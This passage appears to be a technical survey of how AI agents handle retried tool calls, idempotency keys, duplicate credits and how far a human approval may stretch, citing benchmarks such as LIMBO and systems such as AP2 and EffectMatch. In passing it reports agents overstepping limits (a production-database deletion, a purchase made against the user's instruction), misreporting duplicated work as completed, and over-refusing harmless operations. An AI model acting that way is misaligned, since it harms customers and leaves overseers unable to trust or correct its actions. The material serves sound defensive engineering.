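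Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolCaching* that over 40 per cent of the tool calls in a movie-recommendation dataset were repeats. Their cache stores only requests for information, never commands that change something, such as sending a message or starting a transaction. One tool can do both, so a language model classifies each request. The model was nearly 90 per cent accurate across the features it extracted, which include how long a result stays valid. If it mistook a command to send a message for a request to read one, the cache could return an old confirmation and the new message would not be sent.

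### Why similar actions don't form groups

Like the rule that matched credits within a dollar of each other, similarity isn't an equivalence relation. Consider three versions of the apology note:

- A: "Sorry your parcel was late. Here is $20."
- B: "Sorry your parcel was late. Here is $20, and we'll take care of your next delivery."
- C: "Sorry your parcel was late. Here is $20, and your next delivery is free."

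A reader might accept B as a friendlier version of A, and C as a clearer version of B, even though C promises free delivery and A doesn't.

Embeddings let us calculate how far such a chain can drift. If A and B have similarity *t*, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 2*t*² − 1. For a threshold of 0.95, that is about 0.8. After five steps at this threshold, the first and last texts can have a similarity of about zero, which usually means they are unrelated.

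Software that needs definite groups has to impose them. One method, union-find, merges two groups whenever it finds a matching pair between them. Xin and Abouelseoud note that this method produced the groups in their search data, with a language model judging the matches. Union-find guarantees consistent groups, but one wrong match between two groups of ten creates a hundred wrong pairs.

The software could instead choose one action to represent each group and compare every new action only with the representatives. Two members of a group are then at most two steps apart. If an action is close to two representatives, the software still has to pick one, for instance the closer. The groups also depend on which actions came first and so became representatives. This matters more when a harness counts how many different credits the agent has given than when it compares a suspected retry with a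 single earlier call.

### Exact numbers and loose text

One reply is to use similarity only where wording varies. The harness first checks that the tool, customer, order and amount match exactly in canonical form. If they do, it compares the notes by similarity. Actions on orders 118 and 181 then count as different however close their embeddings are, and groups can't drift from one customer or amount to another.

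*SpecBox* (2026) uses part of this design. Before reusing a tool's result, it checks that the new call is to the same tool and that such a call always gives the same result for the same input, then compares the rest by similarity. After their trouble with the chillers, Merchant and colleagues propose going further, with a key that contains both the general intent and the exact parameters.

Results from *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) support separating the parameters. The tests used 10,000 synthetic shopping instructions with the same structure but different items. Every match from an ordinary embedding cache was wrong. The paper's own system, which writes a small program to fill in the details that change, handled over 97 per cent of the instructions, with about 2 per cent of its answers wrong. When the verbs also varied, it handled 84 per cent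 and made more mistakes.

The loose comparison might detect the promise of free delivery, which a content key without the note cannot. A judge is probably better at this than an embedding, since one added promise barely changes the embedding of a long note.

The mixed method depends on finding the exact values. In a tool call, the customer and the amount usually have their own fields, but an email may mention the order number only in its text. Merchant and colleagues' software could interpret "yesterday" but not "June 2020", so it fell back to ordinary similarity for questions with dates like the second. Someone also has to decide which fields must match exactly, so the method loses some of the appeal of a test that needs no rules for each tool.

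As with content keys, a match can trigger a check by a person or a read-back instead of blocking the call. This could also lead to many checks. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 credits are unintended repeats, and the similarity test makes errors at the rates found for the 80 equipment questions. For every 1,000 credits, it would catch about 11 repeats, miss 9, and trigger about 276 needless checks. Checking only when the customer and the amount also match exactly would remove most of the needless checks.

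### The five pairs

The table below assumes the mixed method with a judge that makes no mistakes. The customer and the amount must match exactly, and the judge decides whether the tools perform the same operation and the notes mean the same thing. The judge receives the two calls but not the conversation.

| Pair | Same meaning? | What takes effect | What a limit counts | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
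| 1. Identical retry | Yes | Right: one credit | Right: one | Right: carries over |
| 2. Identical call for a second complaint | Yes | Wrong: second credit blocked | Wrong: one, not two | Wrong if the manager approved a single credit |
| 3. Reworded retry | Yes, if the notes promise the same | Right: one credit | Right: one | Right: carries over |
| 4. Refund after a credit | No, a different operation | Wrong: both go out | Right if it adds up the money: $40 | Right: needs a new one |
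| 5. Two $10 credits for one of $20 | Only the two halves | Wrong: customer is $10 short | Wrong: one, not two | Probably wrong: asks again about an approved total |

If the new note in pair 3 does promise free delivery, the judge will call the actions different. The harness should then check with the manager again but still block the second $20. It therefore needs the judge to decide both whether this is the same credit and whether the note contains anything the manager hasn't seen.

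The verdict on pair 4 depends on what the judge compares. GPT-4.1 labeled all 695 pairs of calls to different tools contradictory, so it would probably allow the refund. A judge that compared purposes might block it, because both payments compensate for the same late parcel, but the harness would then need a separate verdict for approvals.

A judge that could read the conversation might get pair 2 right, because the conversation shows that a second parcel was late. It might also recognise the two halves in pair 5 if it saw the approval for $20. In both cases it would be relying on evidence about what the customer is owed, because the meaning of the calls alone isn't enough to decide.

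## Who should decide that a repeat is a retry: the model, the harness or the service

When the shop's agent requests a $20 credit and gets a timeout, three parties could prevent a second credit. The model could check the customer's account before trying again. The harness could keep a list of unfinished operations and give each one a fixed key. The billing service could accept these keys and carry out at most one operation per key.

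The model, the harness and the service each have information that the others lack. The model has the conversation, which may show that a second parcel was late. The harness handles every tool call and can keep records through a crash. The service receives every copy of a request, including copies made by the network that the model and the harness have no record of.

Mansoor and colleagues leave the model unchanged and wrap its tools in code that checks before retrying. In *IdempotencyBench* (2026), Gopnal Swamy argues from tests of scripted agents that the software executing the calls should prevent duplicates and that prompting can't. In *Did It Happen?* (2026), Sun gave five models identical timeouts, though in some cases the action had completed. Li, who summarises both studies, reports that Sun's models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key.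 Li's own study, from September 2026, is the first of these to compare models, harnesses and services directly.

### Twelve faults in six services

Li built LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents worked on twelve kinds of task, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance team. In most runs, the sandbox introduced one of twelve faults at a chosen call. Agents could wait, ask a simulated operator who knew what had really happened, and list in their final report any operations they were unsure about.

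The study covered nine models from five companies. Most ran in a bare loop that only passed calls and results back and forth, and some also ran in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Li graded all 25,930 episodes against a record of the actual effects, so no model had to judge the results.

In the standard version of the sandbox, only billing and one social media platform accepted idempotency keys. The table shows how often agents using six frontier models and two weaker ones caused duplicates there.

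| Fault | What the agent saw | What had happened | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | The action ran | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | Server error | The action ran | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | Timeout | The action ran 90 seconds after the request | 56% | About 70% |
| Double delivery | Success | The action ran twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models handled lost acknowledgements well because they usually checked before resending. When the request had never run, agents finished the task 99 per cent of the time and caused duplicates in 0.6 per cent of episodes, so they weren't avoiding duplicates simply by giving up.

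The same habit failed with late commits, because the agents checked before the action had run. Of the 297 episodes in which an agent resent the request within a minute, 69 per cent produced a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute also caused a duplicate, nearly always on a service that shows new records only after a delay. On one social media platform, for example, a new post can take three minutes to appear. If the post goes out 90 seconds late, it may not be visible until four and a half minutes after the request. An agent that waits three minutes after the timeout sees no post and publishes another.

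With double delivery, the agent sees only a success message and has no reason to check. The eight models had almost the same duplicate rate, which suggests that the result depended on which tools accepted keys and hardly at all on the model. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a double delivery outside a simulator. On 1 May 2026, an agent service accepted a request, but a proxy in front of it reported an error to the sender, which sent an identical request eight seconds later. The developers fixed this by comparing the contents of requests from each sender over a 30-second window.

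Li also measured how much of the variation in duplicates each factor explained. When an immediate check could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53 per cent of the explained variation and the tool contract for 30 per cent. For late commits and double deliveries, the contract accounted for 81 per cent and the model for 8 per cent.

A way to check can do harm if the agent trusts it too much. Excluding double deliveries, frontier models duplicated 28 per cent of non-idempotent writes when the tool had an up-to-date list of records, and 31 per cent when the list lagged. On tools with no list, they duplicated only 13 per cent, because they usually asked the operator. But LIMBO's operator always knew the truth, and a real operator might have only the same outdated list to consult.

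Li chose how often each fault occurred, so rates that combine several faults don't predict how often a real agent would cause duplicates. With a frontier model, a service that loses many responses but never runs a request late would have far fewer duplicates than these averages suggest.

### Why checking cannot settle a late commit

Li proved that no agent can guarantee exactly one effect by checking alone if the tool accepts no keys and a request may run arbitrarily late. The proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent. Suppose a request for a credit times out at 2:00. In one situation, the request will never run. In the other, it is waiting in a queue and will run at 2:15.

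1. If the request is gone, the customer gets the credit only if the agent sends it again. Suppose the agent always does so by 2:10.
2. Suppose that new credits take two minutes to appear in the account. If the request is in the queue, its credit can't appear before 2:17, so until then the account looks the same in both situations.
3. The agent acts only on what it can see. If it resends by 2:10 when the request is gone, it also resends by 2:10 when the request is in the queue.
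4. The queued request then runs at 2:15, and the customer has $40.

The proof holds for any time limits and however capable the model is. If the agent always finishes within time *T* and new records take time *λ* to appear, any delay longer than *T* + *λ* produces a duplicate. Waiting longer increases *T*, but an even longer delay still produces a duplicate. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent with the same information in both situations makes each choice with the same probability.

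The proof's assumptions also show how an agent could avoid the problem. It could stop without finishing and ask a person, which abandons the assumption in step 1. Or, if the service guarantees that no request runs more than a certain time after it was sent, the agent can wait that long, allow for the delay in showing records, and then check. Few services publish such a limit. When every late request in LIMBO ran after exactly 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes, meaning that the agent completed the task without duplicates. Waiting worked less well when the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours:

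| Method | Completed without duplicates | Average time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys accepted on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

A service can also distinguish the two situations by reporting that a request is still in progress. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) examined a rule that lets an agent resend only after the service has reported the original request as absent. As long as the reports were accurate, no sequence of up to four calls led to a duplicate. Duplicates became possible when the service reported a pending request as absent, so even a careful model depends on the service for accurate information.

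### Why a reused key can

Li's second proof concerns an agent that keeps sending a request with the same key until the service confirms it. The request can't produce more than one credit, because the service carries out at most one request per key and every copy has the same key, including the original waiting in the queue and any copy the network made. It produces at least one credit, because the agent doesn't stop until the service confirms it. The agent never has to find out whether its first attempt worked. If a batch of changes is interrupted, the service must also continue it from where it stopped.

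To see how agents would use such services, Li changed the sandbox so that every write that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted a key. The tool descriptions explained the new field, and nothing else changed. The agents used keys in 98 per cent of episodes with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. In the four models Li compared, it fell from 61 to 9 per cent for late commits and from 74 to 7 per cent for double deliveries. The effect is very large, but Li added this comparison after registering the original hypotheses and describes it as exploratory.

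After a late commit, agents reused the original key in 432 of 490 resends (88 per cent), and none of the 432 led to a duplicate. The simulated services were designed to honour keys, so this result confirms that the simulator worked as the proof requires but doesn't measure how reliably real services honour them. The failures are more informative about agents. In 56 resends, the first attempt had no key, and 68 per cent of these led to duplicates, since a key on the second request can't protect an earlier one that lacked it. In the other two, the agent changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both led to duplicates.

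Services can also handle keys incorrectly. Retinraj describes one that looks up a key when a request arrives but doesn't reserve it while the request is pending. If a retry arrives during that time, both requests pass the check and take effect. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) reports a related problem in software that records decisions about agents' actions. The software saves its main record first and the key's result in a separate step, and it releases the key after any error. If the database saves the record but the confirmation is lost, a retry creates a second record. The researchers found this by reading the code. They didn't observe a duplicate, but the kind of lost confirmation that could cause one occurred once in their tests. Saving the record and the key's result in a single step would prevent such duplicates.

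### How wording affects the model's choice

Even if every write has a key, a model that supplies the key itself still has to choose which one to send. Liu and colleagues tested this choice with RetryBench in late 2026. Each model had to make one decision after a timeout. The prompt gave the original request's key and explained that the service would combine requests with the same key, so resending with that key was always safe. Some prompts also showed a second key that didn't belong to the request. For each wording, the researchers collected 40 decisions across four software tasks, such as creating a release.

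GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, two of OpenAI's models, reused the right key in all 40 decisions whatever the wording. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only under some descriptions.

| How the prompt described the second key | Luna reused the right key | Used the wrong key | Left the operation unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
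| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The word "recovery" seems to have made the wrong key look like the one to use after a failure. Three similar phrases containing "recovery key" had much the same effect, with 27 right choices out of 120, compared with 113 for three neutral descriptions. When the prompt warned that the second key was unrelated, Luna never used it but often failed to retry at all.

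The test was narrow, since all three models ran with reasoning turned off and an agent's history may rarely contain a misleading key. But a harness that had saved the original key could have attached it without leaving the choice to Luna.

LIMBO's tasks end with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate for faults that a check could resolve rose from 12 to 22 per cent. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, which went from 29 to 51 per cent, while frontier models went from 4 to 7. Few real customers include such an instruction, so LIMBO's standard rates may understate how often the weaker models duplicate actions.

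Agents can also make the opposite mistake and leave the work undone. Retinraj gave GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna tasks in which a write timed out without taking effect. With the original instructions and ordinary error messages, they completed 9 of 144 tasks. They completed 142 when a sentence was added explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final effect and not to the number of attempts. The models had apparently read "exactly one" as a limit on their own calls. Yet the agents in LIMBO nearly always finished the work under a similar instruction, so small differences in the setup must matter a lot.

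Weaker models may leave work undone for simpler reasons. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models tasks in which a reply didn't show whether an action had worked. When the action had taken effect, the models completed 67 of 180 tasks, about as many as the 70 they completed without the unclear reply. When it hadn't, they completed only 14. In 235 of the 310 episodes in which the unclear reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the relevant state nor successfully retried. Counting only duplicate credits would make these agents look safer than they are, because many of the shop's customers would get no credit at all.

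### What the harness can contribute

In LIMBO, the choice of production harness made almost no difference. With the standard services, agents in the three production harnesses caused duplicates in 27 to 30 per cent of the relevant episodes, against 26 per cent in the bare loop. Once every service accepted keys, the one model that Li tested in all four settings caused almost no duplicates in any of them. Li restricted the harnesses to the sandbox's tools and gave them the same instructions, which removed some possible differences between them.

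Software below the model can still cause many duplicate actions. In one test, the share of episodes completed without duplicates fell from 72 to 50 per cent when a client silently repeated failed requests up to three times, as many client libraries do. When a response was lost, the client sent the action again before the model had seen an error, so even a model that always checks could not check first.

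Li also built a more careful layer, the guard, which attached keys where services accepted them, checked before resending, blocked repeats it couldn't check, and reported unknown outcomes to the model. With the standard services, it raised the success rate of the weakest of four models from 59 to 76 per cent but did little for the stronger ones. GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate after late commits rose from 50 to 71 per cent with the guard. The guard had announced that it would check before any identical retry, and the model then asked the operator in only 3 per cent of these episodes, down from 12. But the check couldn't detect a request still in progress, so relying on it was a mistake.

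Better checking in the harness would not prevent every duplicate. Li tested a hypothetical harness that could see every pending request, which no real harness can. It succeeded in 87 per cent of episodes, and almost all its remaining duplicates came from requests delivered twice to services without keys. When every service accepted keys and the guard attached them, success rose to 99 per cent.

Li therefore suggests that the harness should *pin* one key to each intended operation. It would attach the key to the first attempt and replace any other key the model supplied on a retry. This would have prevented both kinds of failure among the 490 resends. It also fits AWS's advice, which treats a stable key as the detail everything else depends on.

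It is hard to know which calls belong to the same operation. Li's guard intercepts a call only if it is identical to an earlier one whose outcome is unknown. This is content matching, but much narrower than blocking every identical call. If the service has confirmed the first credit, an identical credit for the second parcel goes through as a new operation, but if the first credit timed out, the guard would treat the second as a retry. A reworded call wouldn't match, so the harness might give it a new key.

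Forcing the model to use the harness's system doesn't solve this. In the pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, one version of the wrapper rejected every write the model tried to make without it. The model still gave repeated work new identifiers, and 7 of 17 runs contained a harmful action, compared with 5 when the model could bypass the wrapper, though the difference is too small to mean much.

The harness can better keep an accurate record of what has happened. *Permission to Retry* (2026) compared four retry policies on the same 42 sequences of events, in both LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and Temporal's workflow system. The results were identical in the two systems, which fits Li's finding that the choice of harness matters little.

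| Policy | Sequences handled correctly, of 42 | Successes reported | Successes confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached retry | 30 | 27 | 15 |
| Stable key | 31 | 27 | 16 |
| Revalidate, then retry | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| Reconcile with a ledger | 42 | 21 | 21 |

The ledger policy never reported a success that the researchers couldn't confirm, and it marked six outcomes as unknown. The stable key policy marked none as unknown and reported 11 successes that the researchers couldn't confirm. An "unknown" is better for the shop than an unconfirmed success, because an employee can then look into the credit before the customer complains.

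Without such records, people may never learn of a duplicate. Li's main experiment produced duplicates in 1,279 episodes. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of them, and in 80 per cent it also listed no operation as uncertain. Checking the final output may not reveal a duplicate either. *Nexus* (2026) describes 24 runs of a six-step job in which the agent's process crashed just after an outside service had completed step three. Every run eventually produced the right output, but the service recorded 174 effects instead of the expected 144.

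A journal in the harness has no entry for such an effect, so the harness still has to query the service. Keeping detailed records also takes work. The full system in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* repeated no effects in 200 tests of crashes and repeated requests, while simpler versions repeated effects in 117, but it ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. When the researchers interfered with how it wrote evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. A shop that issues a few hundred credits a day could easily accept the lower speed, but it would need staff to handle the unresolved cases.

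### What these tests leave open

Most of this evidence is about preventing duplicates once someone has decided how many times an action should happen. LIMBO's tasks require one announcement per platform or one charge per customer, and RetryBench requires exactly one effect. None of the tasks involves a customer who is owed two identical credits, so a harness that refused every identical repeat could do well on them and still deny the customer with two late parcels the second credit.

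In one of LIMBO's successful episodes, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was announcing version 7.11.2 of a product called Lumen on Mastodon. It gave the post the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon", which worked because the task called for only one such post. If the shop's agent named its keys in the same way, it might combine "late-parcel-credit-20" with the customer's number and use that key for both parcels, and the customer would lose the second credit. By LIMBO's measures, this habit would look like good practice.

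These tests also provide little evidence about reworded calls. Li's billing service rejects a reused key if the details have changed, but the study doesn't report what happens when an agent deliberately rewrites a note between attempts. Trofimov and Novikov studied recoveries that included rewritten calls, though a third of the harmful recoveries were not duplicates.

A new experiment could test these cases directly. The customer would be owed either one credit or two, and the agent's second call would be either identical or reworded:

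| Credits owed | Second call | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Identical | One credit |
| One | Reworded | One credit |
| Two | Identical | Two credits |
| Two | Reworded | Two credits |

The first request would fail, succeed without a response, or run late. The key would come from the model, from a harness that compares the requests' contents, or from a harness that uses the shop's complaint number. All the services would honour keys, so any errors would come from deciding which requests belong together. The grader would count missing credits separately from extra ones. The tasks should avoid the phrase "exactly once" and let the agent work out from the conversation how many credits the customer is owed.

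For each of the 36 combinations, a researcher needs about 300 independent runs without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The experiment would therefore take about 10,800 runs, less than half the size of Li's study. If the models kept their keys when they reworded a call and chose new ones for a second parcel, it would be reasonable to let them declare which requests are one operation. If they didn't, but the complaint number worked, the harness should take the key from the shop's records. A harness that only compares contents would fail either the first row or the third, as it does with pairs 1 and 2.

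A shop would still have to weight the results by how often each case occurs. If nearly all its repeated calls are retries, blocking an occasional legitimate credit may cost less than letting duplicates through. The shop could estimate the share of retries by having staff review a few hundred repeated calls in its logs and mark which credits the customer was owed.

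## How far an approved action may change before it needs a new approval

Suppose a manager approves a $20 credit for a late parcel and the agent takes an hour to send it. By then, the agent may have reworded the note, split the credit in two or switched to a refund, or a colleague may have already compensated the customer. The software has to determine whether the approval still covers what the agent is about to do. It applies a rule called the *approval binding*, which specifies the action an approval covers and the details that may change without a new approval.

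Designers disagree about what an approval should bind to. The main options look like this for the $20 credit:

| What the approval binds to | What the manager has approved | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| The exact call | This customer number, "20" and this note | Nothing |
| Chosen fields | $20 in credit for this customer and complaint 1042 | The note, and any other field not on the list |
| The outcome | Complaint 1042 ends up with $20 in compensation | How the agent gets there |
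| A class of actions | Credits of up to $20 for late parcels | The customer, the complaint and the amount, within limits |

Binding an approval to the exact call is easiest to enforce, because the harness only has to compare canonical forms. The last row is a *standing approval*, which allows later actions of a stated kind without a new approval.

### Too many questions or too much permission

If the binding is too tight, the software asks for new approval of changes that nobody cares about, such as "20.00" for "20". Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and found that 15 ask people to approve individual operations. One request to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can produce dozens of prompts, each of which interrupts the developer's other work. Wang and colleagues expect people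 to start pressing "OK" automatically, as they do with browser security warnings, which the paper says users click through more than 90 per cent of the time.

That figure doesn't measure how carefully people read an agent's prompts. Even a high approval rate for agents wouldn't, because if 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a manager who reads every one will approve 98 per cent. A better measure is the share of harmful requests the manager catches.

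Requiring a new approval for smaller changes can make approvals less safe. Suppose a strict rule sends a manager 200 prompts a week, including all three harmful changes, and the manager is so tired of prompts that they catch only one. A looser rule that sent 20 prompts, including two of the harmful changes, would be safer if the manager read them carefully and caught both.

Loose binding has a more obvious drawback. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that the systems they surveyed have no principled way to narrow it again. They attribute Replit Agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 to a configuration that let the agent write to production systems during development work.

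### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European payment law ties a customer's approval of an online payment to the amount and the payee, and lets most other details change. The bank usually has to apply *strong customer authentication*, which means checking two independent things, such as a password and the customer's phone. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds *dynamic linking*, which requires the bank to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code to be specific to both. If either one changes, the code becomes invalid and the customer has to authenticate again.

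The code isn't tied to the goods or to any message sent with the payment. If a shop sends a red shirt instead of a blue one at the same price, the authentication is still valid and the customer has to complain to the shop. This is reasonable because the bank knows where the money is going but may not know what was bought.

A second payment of the same amount to the same payee also needs a new code, because the regulation lets banks accept each code only once. iGrant.io's guide *Payment Authorisation (for Banks)* includes a unique transaction ID and the date and time among the fields tied to the authentication. For a batch of payments, the regulation ties the code to the total amount and the named payees. A payer can therefore approve two payments of €10 as one batch of €20.

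These rules don't apply to a manager who approves store credit, but they are a tested model for such approvals. They don't allow changes to the details that determine who loses money and how much, and each approval can be used only once.

The 2018 rules on dynamic linking remain in force for now, but the EU is replacing the law behind them. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none. At the start of November, the European Parliament still had to hold its second reading, with signature and publication to follow. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. Even if that happens early in 2027, those rules won't apply until late 2028.

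Under the Council of the EU's compromise text of the new law (2026), a bank must authenticate a payer who places an electronic payment order, but not when the payee (here, the merchant) initiates the payment without any involvement of the payer. Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that a purchase doesn't count as initiated by the merchant if the customer told the agent "buy me this", because the customer triggered the payment. The exemption also requires the customer to have given permission to the merchant, whereas a customer who uses an agent usually gives permission to the agent. The law would still let a customer approve payments in advance by setting up a standing mandate with a particular merchant, but only for payments to that merchant. The customer would have to authenticate when setting up the mandate remotely with the bank's involvement.

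### How the Agent Payments Protocol records a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for agents that buy things. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the buyer's permission into two signed records called mandates. The *checkout mandate* proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and the *payment mandate* proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. AP2 calls a mandate *closed* if it covers one final basket and *open* if it only sets limits for a basket that doesn't exist yet.

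If the buyer is present, the purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant signs a record of the basket and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not rely on a language model.
3. The buyer sees the final basket there and signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
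5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the basket it signed, then takes the payment.
6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

The mandates include a hash of the merchant's signed record, so if the basket or the price changes, the approval no longer matches. AP2 also requires a type of signature that comes out differently each time, so the hash changes and the old approval stops matching even if the merchant signs an identical basket again.

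If the buyer delegates the purchase, they sign open mandates in advance. Eco's *AP2 agent payments protocol explained* lists limits they can include, such as permitted merchants and goods, a budget, a date range and rules for repeat purchases. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the buyer's open ones. The merchant and the payment companies then check each relevant limit in ordinary code, even if they use language models for other work.

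Suppose a buyer approves a particular blue shirt for $28 in one case, and in another authorises the agent to buy one shirt for up to $30.

| What changes | Buyer approved the $28 basket | Buyer authorised one shirt for up to $30 |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises to $29 | New approval | Covered |
| The shirt is red | New approval | Covered, unless the limits specify a colour |
| The price rises to $31 | New approval | New approval |
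| The agent wants a second shirt | New approval | New approval |

To keep an agent from using one permission for several baskets, AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. It also forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous one. If a receipt gets lost, the agent can't start again with a new mandate, because the first purchase may have gone through. The rule prevents the agent from buying a second shirt, but the buyer may have none until someone finds out what happened.

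AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should turn a request into limits, so a mandate can accurately record the agent's misunderstanding of the request. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access to the shop that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop sees a valid permission, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes converting the request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "no purchase", and having the user approve those limits before the agent starts. This seems right, because the shop will check those limits. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets standards for card payments, is developing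 a way for companies involved in a payment to see what the consumer authorised.

### EffectMatch: comparing the result with the approval

A check on the request can't catch everything, because an approved request may do more than its text suggests. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The application has approved that change, but a database trigger, which is code that runs automatically when a record changes, also adds a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, compares what the operation changed with what the application approved.

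Before the operation runs, the application supplies the approved changes as a *multiset*, a list in which order doesn't matter but repeats count. EffectMatch then collects the actual changes in the same form and gives one of three verdicts:

- *Exact* means that it has a complete record of the changes and they match the approval.
- *Diverged* means that the record is complete but doesn't match.
- *Indeterminate* means that it can't establish whether it has seen every change.

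To establish completeness, the software must identify every route by which the operation could make a lasting change. For databases, EffectMatch checks before the operation starts that each route is either monitored or blocked, and it does not run the operation if it finds one that is neither.

Suppose the shop approves one change, a $20 credit for complaint 1042, and compares the type of operation, the complaint and the amount.

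| What the operation changed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One $20 credit for complaint 1042 | Exact |
| Two $20 credits for complaint 1042 | Diverged |
| One $20 credit and an email to the customer | Diverged |
| Two $10 credits for complaint 1042 | Diverged |
| One $20 credit, but the email records are unavailable | Indeterminate |

The fourth verdict depends on how the shop describes a change. If it compared only the total compensation for the complaint before and after, two $10 credits would be exact. A description can also be too loose. Zhang and colleagues point out that a comparison limited to the number and type of database writes can't distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ only in one customer's name.

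How EffectMatch handles a mismatch depends on the service. A database can hold the changes in an unfinished transaction, so EffectMatch can compare them and cancel everything before it takes effect. Many outside services can't hold changes, so EffectMatch restricts the request in advance and inspects the result afterwards. If the result is diverged or indeterminate, it stops later steps that depend on the action, but it can't undo what has already happened, such as the delivery of an unapproved email to the customer.

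### When an approval expires

In EffectMatch, an approval also covers only one execution and depends on the current state of the task. If the shop's accounts department blocks a supplier after approving an invoice, the approval no longer permits the payment. The software marks the approval as used before making the first change, so a crash can't make it available again, and any later retry needs new authority from the application.

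Requiring a new approval for an identical retry goes further than the earlier tables, where the original approval was assumed to carry over. This makes sense when a service doesn't accept idempotency keys. If the service honours them, a retry with the original key is safe, and asking the manager again achieves nothing. It would be better for an approval to cover only one operation, including every attempt that carries that operation's key.

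The rule about changed state also needs to specify which changes cancel an approval. The approval should lapse only when a fact that the manager relied on has changed, for example because a colleague has already compensated the customer or the carrier's records show that the parcel wasn't late. If any change to the customer's account cancelled the approval, the manager would have to approve the credit again whenever the customer bought something.

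### What the tests of EffectMatch show

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. For twelve tasks, they worked out the approved result in advance from the request, the starting data and the business rules. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel whatever part of an order hadn't shipped. The approved result cancelled a phone case, refunded 35 and left a delivered phone alone. When the researchers raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected it.

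They then introduced four types of fault, which produced a wrong result in 39 combinations of task and fault. Each combination ran three times, and EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results. They also tested omissions and duplicates on 206 tasks, using the saved result of a correct run as the approved outcome. The table shows how many wrong results each method saved.

| Tasks and fault | Runs | No checks | Cancel if a tool reports an error | EffectMatch |
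|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, omitted write | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 12 tasks, duplicated write | 36 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 tasks, altered value | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 12 tasks, extra field changed | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 206 tasks, omitted write | 618 | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| 206 tasks, duplicated write | 618 | 138 | 138 | 0 |

In the twelve tasks, 27 of the 36 duplicated writes left the right result, and EffectMatch allowed all 27. The method that cancelled after any tool error blocked 12 of them. On the 206 tasks without faults, the same method discarded 21 of 618 correct results because the agent had hit an error, even though it had recovered. These results support comparing outcomes instead of counting calls or errors.

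The perfect scores came from a fairly easy comparison, because the software already had the right answer and a full record of the changes. For the 206 tasks, the right answer came from a previous run, which a shop about to issue a new credit wouldn't have. The twelve tasks are better evidence for that situation, but the researchers wrote the specifications by hand and didn't measure how long a business would take to write them or how often it would make mistakes.

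A separate test shows why the extra information matters. The researchers built 38 pairs of operations that looked identical before they ran, but one in each pair had a hidden effect. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which to approve. It approved 8 pairs and refused or escalated the other 30, which meant accepting 8 harmful operations and holding up 30 harmless ones. A human approver with the same information would face the same problem. Comparing the results after the operations ran sorted all 38 pairs correctly.

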